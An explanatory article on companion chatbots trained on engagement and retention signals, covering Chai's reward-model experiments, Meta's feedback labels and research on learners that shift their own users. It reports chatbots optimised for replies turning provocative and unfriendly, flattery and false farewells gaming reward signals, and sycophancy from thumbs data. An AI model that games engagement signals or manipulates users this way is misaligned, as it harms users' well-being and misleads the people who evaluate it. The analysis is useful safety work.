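# Companion Chatbots Trained on Engagement and Retention Signals

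## Companion apps and the feedback loop in question

Companion platforms offer chatbots that play invented characters, which people use mainly for company, role-play, romance or emotional support. The best known are Character.AI, Replika, Chai, Talkie and the AI characters in Meta's social apps. Some of these companies train their chatbots on signs that people keep talking and come back. This training might change a platform's audience, either by changing the users themselves or by changing which people stay, and that audience then supplies the data for the next version. It is not yet known whether this happens on real platforms, or by which of the two routes.

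### What people do on these services

Character.AI users start a session by choosing a character that another user has made, such as a romantic partner, fictional figure, mentor or therapist, or by making their own. A character's maker sets its name, voice, description and greeting, and can then publish it for others to chat with, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The chat opens with the character's greeting and continues for as long as the user likes.

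Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 donated chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 100 messages a session. The researchers used language models to sort the sessions by theme. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of them, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and role-play with illicit or taboo content in 30.7%. Yet only 11.8% of the people surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, while 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words.

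These percentages are rough because the donors were volunteers and a love scene in a fantasy plot may count as intimacy even if it meant little to the person who typed it. Still, a company that uses behaviour to infer what its users want will get a different answer from one that asks them.

### Who runs them, and what pays for them

Luka runs Replika, Chai Research runs Chai, and the Chinese AI company MiniMax runs Talkie. Two former Google employees founded Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, in 2021. Google licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders in 2024, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

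Character.AI has the best-documented finances of the group because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, amid lawsuits and state investigations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, describes the sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court. Adams said the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, or about 44 cents per monthly user. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million, and advertising, which the company had launched only in mid-2025, brought in $2.5 million. The company was losing $8–9 million a month.

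Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing alone between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment*. Longer conversations leave more room for advertisements, but every reply costs money to generate. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber chats, and ends when the subscriber loses interest. Maximising the number of messages is not the obvious goal with either source of income, but both give the company a reason to want users to return.

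Character.ai announced on 2 December 2026 that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for its platform and models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale, which still needed a judge's approval, would include adult users' accounts and chat histories but not those of under-18s. The draft contract also listed usage data and training sets among the assets, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). Under those terms, a buyer would get most of what it needs to train a new model on the behaviour of the old model's users.

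Much less data is available on the rivals. MiniMax (2026) reported $42.6 million in revenue from its "AI-native products" for the first half of 2026, but that figure includes the video generator Hailuo AI, so it gives only an upper limit on Talkie's revenue.

### How the software learns

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next word well. On a companion platform, the model typically receives the character's description followed by the conversation so far, and it writes the character's next message. A character may seem to get to know someone within a conversation because the model has more text about that person to work from, but chatting does not by itself change the parameters. They stay the same until the company trains a new model.

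Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on examples that the company selects, which makes some kinds of reply more likely. Staff cannot read millions of chats to choose these examples, so the company uses a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and scores a candidate reply by predicting how well users will receive it. The company may train the reward model on people's explicit ratings or on engagement labels, which it derives from behaviour such as whether the user wrote back. It can then generate several replies and send the one with the highest score, or fine-tune the chatbot towards replies that score well.

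The company can check whether a new version is better by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. A common measure is retention, the share of new users who are active a set number of days after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start and 80 are active 30 days later, day-30 retention is 8%. The company keeps the version with the better result. Engineers call this comparison of whole versions an outer loop, and the training of any single version the inner loop.

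### Two ways for an audience to shift

Much of machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model's behaviour doesn't affect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what can happen when that assumption fails. An "auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained on summer data also faces a shift when it encounters snowy roads in January, but that shift is ordinary because the predictor's behaviour doesn't cause it.

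They write x for the input and y for the outcome that the system has to predict. In a news recommender, x is the user and y is what the user clicks. The data as a whole follow a joint distribution with two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), here the mix of users. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which can look like an improvement in the recommender's performance. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), or what a given user responds to. People who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more credible afterwards, and presumably take more interest in similar stories.

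On a companion platform, the same split separates composition change, where different people stay, leave or supply more of the data, from within-user change, where the same people come to want, say or reward different things. The match is exact only if x stands for a person. A reward model takes in text, and if x is the text of a conversation, a user who starts to write more intimately changes P(x) even though nobody has joined or left. A company therefore cannot tell the two kinds of change apart from pooled message logs alone and has to follow individual users.

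Character.AI's public figures show how easy the mistake is. The service had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and its chief executive at the time put average use at 80 minutes a day, as The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reported. By the bankruptcy filing it was 12 million users and 120 minutes. It looks as if people had become more attached. But suppose that 8 million people left who had averaged 20 minutes a day, and that the other 12 million changed nothing at all. The average would still climb to 120:

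(20 × 80 − 8 × 20) / 12 = 120

The two averages are consistent with individual users changing a great deal or not at all. Nobody has explained how either average was computed, new users arrived in the meantime, and in October 2025 the company began barring under-18s from open-ended chat. Any effect of that ban on the audience came from a management decision, not the model.

A self-induced shift in the data is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false by helping drivers brake. A companion chatbot that helped a shy user find friends and log off would also shift its data.

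### When a learner exploits the shift

A system can change its users by accident. It is a further matter whether training pushes it to do so, and here Krueger and colleagues use four terms:

- An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, come to show the behaviour more often than chance.
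- It is *hidden* from a learner that would not.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive when it actually shows the behaviour.

If some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to drive those users away, since losing them would raise its score. The incentive stays hidden from an algorithm that learns from one prediction at a time, because it gets no information about how its choices affect the later audience. An outer loop that compares recommenders after they have run for a while does get that information, which can reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender may not drive those users away, since that may be too hard to learn, or better predictions may be an easier way to raise the score.

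Two simple "unit tests" check when this happens. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right answer is zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so the learner can accept an error now in exchange for an easier task later. In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The learner is set up to count only the immediate reward, so it should defect every time.

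Ordinary learners without an outer loop passed both tests. The next experiments added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies the settings that govern their learning. With large populations, the learners often failed, although performance was measured the same way as before. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without an outer loop in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating.

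They propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. A learner that makes its copy of the environment easier soon leaves it to another learner and loses its relative advantage. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in some runs with small populations and very frequent replacement.

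They also simulated a news recommender with several types of user and article. At each step the program draws a user, choosing loyal types more often. The recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks an article according to their interests. That user type then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes the top article, and its interest in that article's topic always goes up. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 recommenders at a time, and 20 matched trials without it.

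With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The user base also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, the outer loop produced more of both kinds of shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was lower. Context swapping had worked in the unit tests but was ineffective here.

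The comparison shows that an outer loop can exploit a shift in users where one exists, with no change to the measure of success. The simulation is not evidence that real users shift because, as the authors stress, they wrote two rules that make the simulated users shift. Ordinary recommenders also moved these users.

An A/B test on day-30 retention has the relevant feature, because retention reflects whatever a version has done to its users over the month, and a version normally keeps the same users for the whole test. A label such as "the user replied" covers only the next moment. Day-30 retention also reflects plain improvements in quality, and the figure alone cannot show whether a version won by being better or by changing its users. The analogy is limited, though, since a company that compares a handful of versions over several weeks selects far less intensely than an algorithm that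 repeatedly copies the winners among 20 learners.

### The loop and its three conditions

Put together, the suspected loop on a companion platform runs as follows:

users' behaviour → engagement labels → new model versions → the version the company keeps → users' behaviour

For the loop to close and to push in a consistent direction, three things have to be true:

1. The model changes who stays or what users do. An A/B test can establish this, though a difference in retention leaves open whether any individual has changed.
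2. The changed data shape the next model. This fails if the company trains once and stops, or if it trains on data that its own users did not produce.
3. Training or version selection favours some models because of the change they cause. It is not enough that the winning model happens to change its users; the change has to be part of why it wins.

If a chatbot bores casual users and the platform then retrains it on data from the users who remain, there is a feedback loop, even if no stage of training favours the departures. If the platform also selects versions in a way that favours the departures, each round adds to the drift. The evidence for these conditions comes from different companies. Chai has published experiments on a single round of optimisation, while Meta has described a system that it retrains repeatedly.

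## How user behaviour becomes training labels

A training label on a companion platform is usually a 1 or a 0 for a single chatbot response, where 1 means that the response was well received. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) explains that Chai's researchers took these labels from user behaviour because human labelling is slow and expensive, and because annotators may find it hard to judge how engaging a response is. However, the log records only the user's action, which can have many causes.

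### Replies and endings

The simplest signal is whether the user wrote back. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta counts a response from its AI characters as a success if the user continues the conversation within 10 minutes. Chai instead looks at where the conversation ended, and assumes that the last response, or the last few, put the user off and that the earlier ones did not.

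People also end conversations because they need to sleep, their bus has arrived, or the platform cuts them off. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and its chart of conversation lengths has a spike at 70, where users reached the limit. A label based on when the user stopped would count these endings against the chatbot's last message. Slow responses also shorten conversations. Average length fell by 3% when Chai deliberately delayed responses by one second, and by 6% when it delayed them by two.

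A user's reply does not imply approval. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) derived labels from conversations with BlenderBot, an experimental Meta chatbot. One label recorded whether the user replied at all, and another whether the reply had at least 20 words. They note that a long reply may be a tirade. They then had the chatbot generate 20 candidate responses and kept the one predicted to score highest on a given label. Selecting for replies raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, as judged by a language model. Crowdworkers liked the selected responses no better than the original chatbot's. The researchers suspect that some of these responses provoke people into answering. A label that required a joyful reply of at least five words had the opposite effect and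 halved the share of controversial responses.

### Regenerated and edited responses

Many companion apps have a button that replaces the chatbot's latest response with a new one. Chai treats a press of this button as a sign that the response was unsatisfactory, and no press as a sign that it was acceptable. The second assumption is weak, since a bored user can leave without pressing the button.

Regenerating a reply may not mean the user is dissatisfied, either. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye regenerate mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to get their own "perfect moment". Someone who asks for a third version of a love scene may be more absorbed than someone who accepts the first.

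Some apps also let users edit the chatbot's response. Chai interprets an edit as a sign of great frustration because it typically follows several failed retries. However, people who treat the chat as joint fiction may edit a line just as part of the writing. Unlike the other signals here, an edit also shows what the user wanted instead, but Chai's dataset recorded only whether the user made one.

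### Ratings, thumbs and hearts

Explicit ratings look less ambiguous, but they are scarce. In a blog post about its reward model, Chai Research said it served over 70 million responses a day. Users retried about 20% of them (14 million), edited 3% (2.1 million) and gave star ratings to 1% (700,000). There were also about 6 million conversation endings a day. Chai asks for a rating on 5% of responses, so if that figure and the 1% describe the same period, users ignore roughly four in five requests.

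The ratings are also heavily skewed. On a scale of one to four stars, 84.3% of ratings were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. A reward model could be right 84% of the time by always predicting four stars, so most of the information is in the few low ratings. Oddly, users retry a fifth of all responses but give four stars to more than four-fifths of those they rate. Perhaps satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, or perhaps a retry indicates much less dissatisfaction than Chai assumes.

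Reactions are even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) studied heart emoji reactions on Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, where users have to press and hold a message to react. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages got a heart. The rest were labelled 0, including any that users loved but didn't give a heart. Users often gave hearts as a friendly way to end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Refusals rarely got hearts, even when refusing was right.

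OpenAI says a thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But the company also believes that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of an April 2025 ChatGPT update helped weaken the main safeguard against sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

### Coming back another day

Chai's main measure of success is day-30 retention, which counts a user as retained if they send even one message that day. Retention is hard to turn into a label for a single response, because a user may have read hundreds of responses by then. It also depends on school holidays, notifications, prices and rival apps. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from responses than hearts are.

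Quicker signals, such as hearts and thumbs ratings, are only loosely related to retention. On Meta AI, users whose share of hearted responses on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. If 50% of one group returned, 8% higher odds would mean that about 52% of the other did. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on their first day, but it does not establish that the liked responses caused anyone to return. People who already enjoy talking to chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

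### Chai's rules applied to one conversation

Irvine and colleagues define three labels. A response counts as engaging if:

- the user sends at least K further messages after it;
- the user does not regenerate it; or
- the user gives it at least a set number of stars, when there is a rating.

These are alternative rules, each of which can train its own reward model. With K = 1, any further message is enough. (The paper's formula for this rule gives one response both labels, so the example below follows its description in words.)

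Dana, an invented user, plays a stowaway on a ship, and the chatbot plays the captain. She sends five messages and gets a response to each. In the first response, the captain finds her. In the second, he questions her, and she gives the response three stars when the app asks for a rating. In the third, he declares his love, and she enjoys this so much that she regenerates the response to see another version, then continues from the new one. The fourth ends on a cliffhanger, but it is late and she writes that she has to sleep. The fifth is a good-night message, and she closes the app.

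| Response | Messages she sends afterwards | K = 1 | K = 2 | Not regenerated | Four stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no rating |
| 2. Questioning | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Declaration, first version | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no rating |
| 4. Cliffhanger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no rating |
| 5. Good night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no rating |

Dana liked all five responses, but her favourite scene fails the regeneration rule, and the cliffhanger fails at K = 2 because of her bedtime. The questioning scene would pass if the threshold were three stars. Chai also tried a combined label that requires two further messages and no regeneration, and only the first two responses pass it.

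Some of these errors matter little across millions of conversations. Users leave for bed during good and bad scenes alike, which adds noise but doesn't favour any kind of response. An error that always affects the same kind of response is worse, because the reward model learns it. A good-night message nearly always comes just before the conversation ends, so Chai's first rule penalises it however kind it is. Meta's heart label has the opposite fault and favours farewells.

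### Four biases in Meta's signal models

Nie and colleagues trained reward models to predict several of these signals for Meta's AI characters, and found four biases of this systematic kind.

The timing of users' reactions distorts thumbs-up labels in two ways. First, users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the concrete answer. A model trained on these labels therefore gives a low score to the question that made the good answer possible. A chatbot can score better by skipping the question and writing a long answer, even if it has misunderstood what the user wants. Second, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Flattery and farewells then score well wherever they occur. When Han and colleagues trained Meta AI strongly towards heart reactions, it began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

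The third bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative labels differs between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose, for illustration, that two types receive equally many ratings, and that 90% are positive in the first and 30% in the second. A reward model that always predicts a thumbs-up for the first type and a thumbs-down for the second is right 80% of the time, even though it ignores the quality of the response. This does no harm when the company compares two responses that leave the conversation in the same type, since both get the same score. But a response that turns a detective story into a flirtation may score higher merely because it changes the type.

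The fourth bias is that the reward models relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. If someone has just written they are having a wonderful time, almost any next response gets a high score. A chatbot version can then look good because the company happened to score it on cheerful conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points to a related problem. Researchers usually attribute written feedback to the latest response, although the user may be objecting to an earlier one.

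Meta does not report how large these biases are. It does report that, in a small study, predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgements, so the signals carry information about quality. But Meta judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as additional scores for choosing training examples.

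### Whether continued use reveals a preference

Even if a label showed perfectly which responses keep people talking, it might not show what they want. Economists call the assumption that people's choices show what they want *revealed preference*. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that relies on this assumption to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

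Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's wishes as what the person really wants. The user goes through a series of items, which on a companion platform could be the chatbot's responses. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
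- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next one automatically. The authors call this *moreishness*.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net gain of v − W per item. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

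Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. Take v = 2 and W = 1, and compare two ways of changing the same chatbot:

| Version | q | p | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
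| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 5 items to 8, but one makes the user better off and the other makes the user worse off. The company cannot tell from average session length which change it has made. If it raises p to 0.85, the net value falls below zero and the user quits altogether, even though engagement had only risen until then.

Moreishness can come with higher value, since a more gripping story may also be a better one. Suppose that v rises steadily with p, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3 at p = 1, while q stays at 0.8. The user's net value then rises until p is about 0.55 and falls after that, but sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.90, where the net value reaches zero. A company that optimises session length would therefore push p past the point that is best for the user. This happens even though the platform in the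 model aims only to make its users happy, because it mistakes their behaviour for their preference.

In this model a return visit is better evidence than a long session, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. This favours retention as a measure, but a return shows only that the expected net value is above zero, which is true of both altered versions in the table. A return also depends on W, since someone with few other sources of company may keep coming back to a mediocre chatbot because the alternative is worse.

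The model has limits as an account of companion chat. It treats items as independent, whereas a chatbot's response depends on everything before it. It assumes that users can correctly predict how a visit will go. It also assumes that their tastes stay fixed, so it can explain how a platform misreads people but not how it might change them. Finally, people's plans may not always reflect what they really want, since someone may be glad afterwards that they spent an evening talking, even if they hadn't meant to.

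Asking for a rating does not fully solve the problem, because people usually give one in the moment too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that users rated conversations with "disempowerment potential" more favourably than average. The term means a risk of undermining the user's own judgement or control. The ratings came from people who chose to rate a general assistant, and they do not show what those people thought a month later.

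## Chai's experiments with one round of optimisation

In March 2023, Irvine and colleagues published what is still the clearest public experiment on optimising a companion chatbot for retention. They used engagement labels from Chai's users to steer a chatbot, then ran randomised tests of whether people talked for longer and came back. The chatbot was small and clumsy by 2026 standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current apps. The more lasting result is that the label with the largest effect on conversation length had the smallest effect on retention.

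### Choosing one response out of four

Chai's method had four steps:

1. The team took GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, in a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Training on ordinary conversations had made the responses bland.
2. They trained a reward model on the engagement labels. It was a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and it estimated the probability that a response would earn the label 1.
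3. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated N candidate responses, usually four. These differed because a language model picks each word partly at random.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest score.

Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, or rejection sampling. Suppose Dana, the invented stowaway, tells the captain that she was hiding, not stealing. The chatbot generates four responses, and three reward models score them (the scores are also invented).

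| Candidate response | Dana continues | Dana does not regenerate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain nods and walks off | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| He calls her a liar and demands to know who sent her | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| He recalls hiding on a ship as a boy and gives her bread | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| He forgets the ship and asks about her job | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The model that predicts continuation selects the accusation, which is hard to leave unanswered. The other two select the response about the bread. The chatbot is the same in all three cases, and only the choice among its responses differs.

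Choosing from only four candidates limits how much the reward model can change the chatbot's responses. If a share p of the responses the chatbot generates are of some kind, the chance that at least one of four candidates is of that kind is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is never more than 4p. A kind of response that the chatbot gives 1% of the time without the reward model can rise to at most 3.9%, however highly the reward model scores it.

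### Twelve hours or thirty days

Chai ran two kinds of A/B test. In the quick one, it randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and followed them for 12 hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 conversations. The outcome was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per conversation. Chai excluded conversations of more than 100 messages because a few very long ones would have made the average unstable. A change that stretched a 90-message conversation to 150 would therefore have lowered the average.

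The slow test measured retention. It split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and kept each group on the same chatbot for 30 days, though people could still switch between characters. Normally, a reward model got a slow test only if it had beaten the previous best on conversation length. The company, now called Chai AI, wrote on its engineering blog that a drawback of measuring retention was that a bad model may spoil the app for the people who get it.

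All the published results are relative to a group that used the chatbot without a reward model during the same period. Irvine and colleagues chose this comparison because the app and its audience kept changing, so absolute figures from different months would not be comparable.

### More data made conversations longer

The quick tests showed a regular relationship between the amount of training data and conversation length. A row of data is one chatbot response with the conversation before it and its label. Using between 62,000 and 24 million rows, the researchers fitted this line:

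Gain in length (%) = 11.4 × log₁₀(rows) − 50.3

Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points. The fitted line gives a gain of about 4% at 62,000 rows and 34% at 24 million. The measured gain at 24 million was higher, about 50%, because partway through the series the team also gave the reward model more of the conversation as input, which added about 14 points. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. More labelled behaviour from a company's own users therefore helped more than a bigger reward model, although each additional million rows helped less than the million before.

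Generating more candidates also lengthened conversations, by 6.9% with eight candidates and 13.6% with sixteen, compared with four. But doubling the candidates doubles the compute needed for each response, and Chai stayed with four.

The choice of label made a large difference, and predicting whether the user would continue worked best in these tests. With 12 million rows, a reward model trained on that label raised conversation length by 50.9%, while one that predicted whether the user would regenerate the response raised it by 20.6%. Star ratings produced smaller gains of 8.7% for predicting at least two stars, 9.8% for at least three, and 1.2% for four, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. Avoiding bad responses seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

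### Length and retention come apart

The main experiment followed four groups of new users for 30 days. One group used the plain chatbot, and the other three used it with a small GPT-2 reward model, trained on a different label for each group.

| The reward model predicts that | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
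| the user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| both happen | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The continuation label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The regeneration label barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much as the continuation label did. The combined label had the highest retention, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the regeneration label, so it may not be better.

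These percentages are easy to misread because Irvine and colleagues don't publish the plain chatbot's retention rate. If that rate were 8%, then out of 10,000 new users in each group, 800 would be active on day 30 with the plain chatbot, 897 with the continuation label, 998 with the regeneration label and 1,042 with both. The gain of "over 30%" would be 2.4 percentage points, and about nine in ten people in every group would be inactive on day 30.

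The gain looks larger when considering the next training set. Whatever the starting rate, a 30.3% increase means that at least 23% of the people active on day 30 (30.3 out of every 130.3) would not have been active that day with the plain chatbot. This is good evidence for the first condition of the feedback loop, that the model changes who stays or what users do. The paper does not describe the additional people, who might be lonelier than the rest or harder to please.

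One possible reason that conversation length and retention diverged is that some responses prolong a conversation without making the user want another one the next day. A cliffhanger or an insult invites an answer, and Pang and colleagues found that selecting for user replies made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly. A user who regenerates a response is reacting to that particular response, so the regeneration label may be closer to a judgement of quality. However, all three reward models cut the regeneration rate by about 8%, so fewer rejected responses can't alone explain why their retention differed.

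A composition effect is another possible explanation. Suppose that the 800 people who stay with the plain chatbot average 12 messages per conversation. With a better version, they chat as much as before, and another 200 people, who average 7, also stay. If everyone has equally many conversations, the average falls to 11, although nobody is talking less. A version that keeps more casual users can therefore have an unimpressive average conversation length. The cap of 100 messages may also hide gains among the most talkative users. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

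Whatever the reason, the result suggests a problem with Chai's screening rule. A reward model that raised length by only 3.6% would not normally have qualified for a 30-day test, yet this one improved retention more than the model that raised length the most. A company that screens versions by a quick measure may discard the ones that would have retained the most users.

The gaps between the groups also widened over the month, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. This pattern fits a power law better than the exponential decline in retention that Irvine and colleagues infer from it. If both groups shrank exponentially at different rates, the ratio between them would grow faster and faster, but the measured gaps widened ever more slowly. Under a power law, retention on day k is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, and a better chatbot has a smaller b. Chai's next paper used a power law. If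 the pattern continued, the groups would keep diverging after day 30, but slowly.

### Limits of the experiment

The paper is an unfinished company preprint. It gives the benefit of one setting as "X%", refers readers to "section X" and contains a drafting note about possibly adding a line. The abstract claims increases in length of up to 70%, more than any of the paper's tables show.

The margins of error also understate how much results varied between tests. The same small reward model raised the same chatbot's conversation length by 28% in one quick test and by 37% in another, although the stated margins were about 1 and 3 points. The four groups in the main experiment ran side by side, so comparisons between them are more reliable. Nobody outside Chai has repeated that experiment.

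More seriously, the study did not measure welfare. It has no data on users' mood, sleep or loneliness, or on whether they wished they used the app less. The researchers assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return, and they treat longer use as a sign of enjoyment. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, also published in 2023, lists harm to users' well-being among the risks of an unregulated platform, but it attributes the danger to users who design unsafe chatbots. Chai directly controls a different source of risk, a reward model that favours engaging responses across every character.

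Finally, the experiment covers only one round. The reward model selected responses, but the chatbot's parameters never changed, and the team did not train a new reward model on data from the users the first one had retained. Irvine and colleagues left that to future work, proposing a "data fly-wheel" that would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. However, according to the engineering blog, Chai had sampled its training signals across different dates and from several types of chatbot, so users of older models already influenced what users of the new one would see.

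### Chai's training since 2023

Chai's second experimental paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested a cheaper way to improve the product by combining three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and picking one at random for each response. Each model sees the whole conversation, including the others' responses, so the models influence one another. All three also used best-of-N selection with the 2023 reward model. In 30-day A/B tests, the blend had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5.

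The comparison with GPT-3.5 doesn't show that blending alone makes up for size, because Chai had fine-tuned the three small models on conversations and added a reward model to each, but appears to have used GPT-3.5 unmodified. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, with 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

Vicuna, one of the three small models, lost more users than the blend at the start but then lost them more slowly. Lu and colleagues estimate that it would catch up after about a year, but their fitted coefficients imply that it would do so much earlier, around day 32 if the logarithms are base 10. On either figure, a company choosing between the two by A/B test would get a different winner depending on how long it ran the test.

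After that, the record consists mostly of Chai's own announcements. The company's *Applied Research* page lists only two papers, from March 2023 and January 2024. A timeline on Chai AI's website gives dates for later changes but no methods or data. According to the timeline, Chai moved from selecting responses to training the chatbot itself in May 2023, two months after the first paper. Chai had described the appeal of this on its engineering blog, saying that reinforcement learning could match best-of-N quality while generating a single response.

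PPO (proximal policy optimisation) scores the chatbot's responses with a reward model and adjusts its parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs of responses in which one was preferred. GRPO and GSPO generate several responses to the same message and reinforce those that score above the group's average. None of these methods has best-of-4's fixed limit on how much more often a kind of response can appear, so a rare kind can become common over many steps.

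| Date | Change that Chai reports | Trains the chatbot's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Best-of-4 selection | No |
| May 2023 | PPO, to make sessions less likely to end | Yes |
| June 2023 | Reward model trained on 100 million signals | No |
| November 2023 | Blending | No |
| December 2023 | Best-of-8 selection | No |
| March 2024 | DPO | Yes |
| March 2025 | GRPO | Yes |
| June 2026 | GSPO | Yes |

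Chai also changed how it compares versions. Its founder, William Beauchamp, described the new system in an early-2025 interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. Staff and outside developers can submit a model, which goes to 5,000 users, who rate it. Beauchamp said this had cut the feedback cycle from 30 days to about three hours, and that Chai was testing at least 100 models a week, up from perhaps three.

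That is a much more intense outer loop than a handful of month-long A/B tests, but three-hour ratings can't measure how a model affects its audience over a month. Earlier models can still influence the ratings, because they attracted and kept the users who now rate new candidates. Beauchamp called the system a "data flywheel", but he described fast evaluation and gave no figures on how well the quick ratings predict retention. The 2023 results are a reason not to assume that they predict it well.

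Retention remains a target. Chai AI's *Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (June 2026) claimed that a model trained with GSPO had raised day-30 retention by 4%. If the gain is relative and the starting rate was 8%, the new rate would be about 8.3%. The press release gives no group sizes or margin of error. It also reports that in 2024 Chai let "power users" fine-tune chatbots, and that these chatbots reached nearly twice the engagement of the company's own. If so, some of Chai's most committed users shaped chatbots directly as well as through their behaviour.

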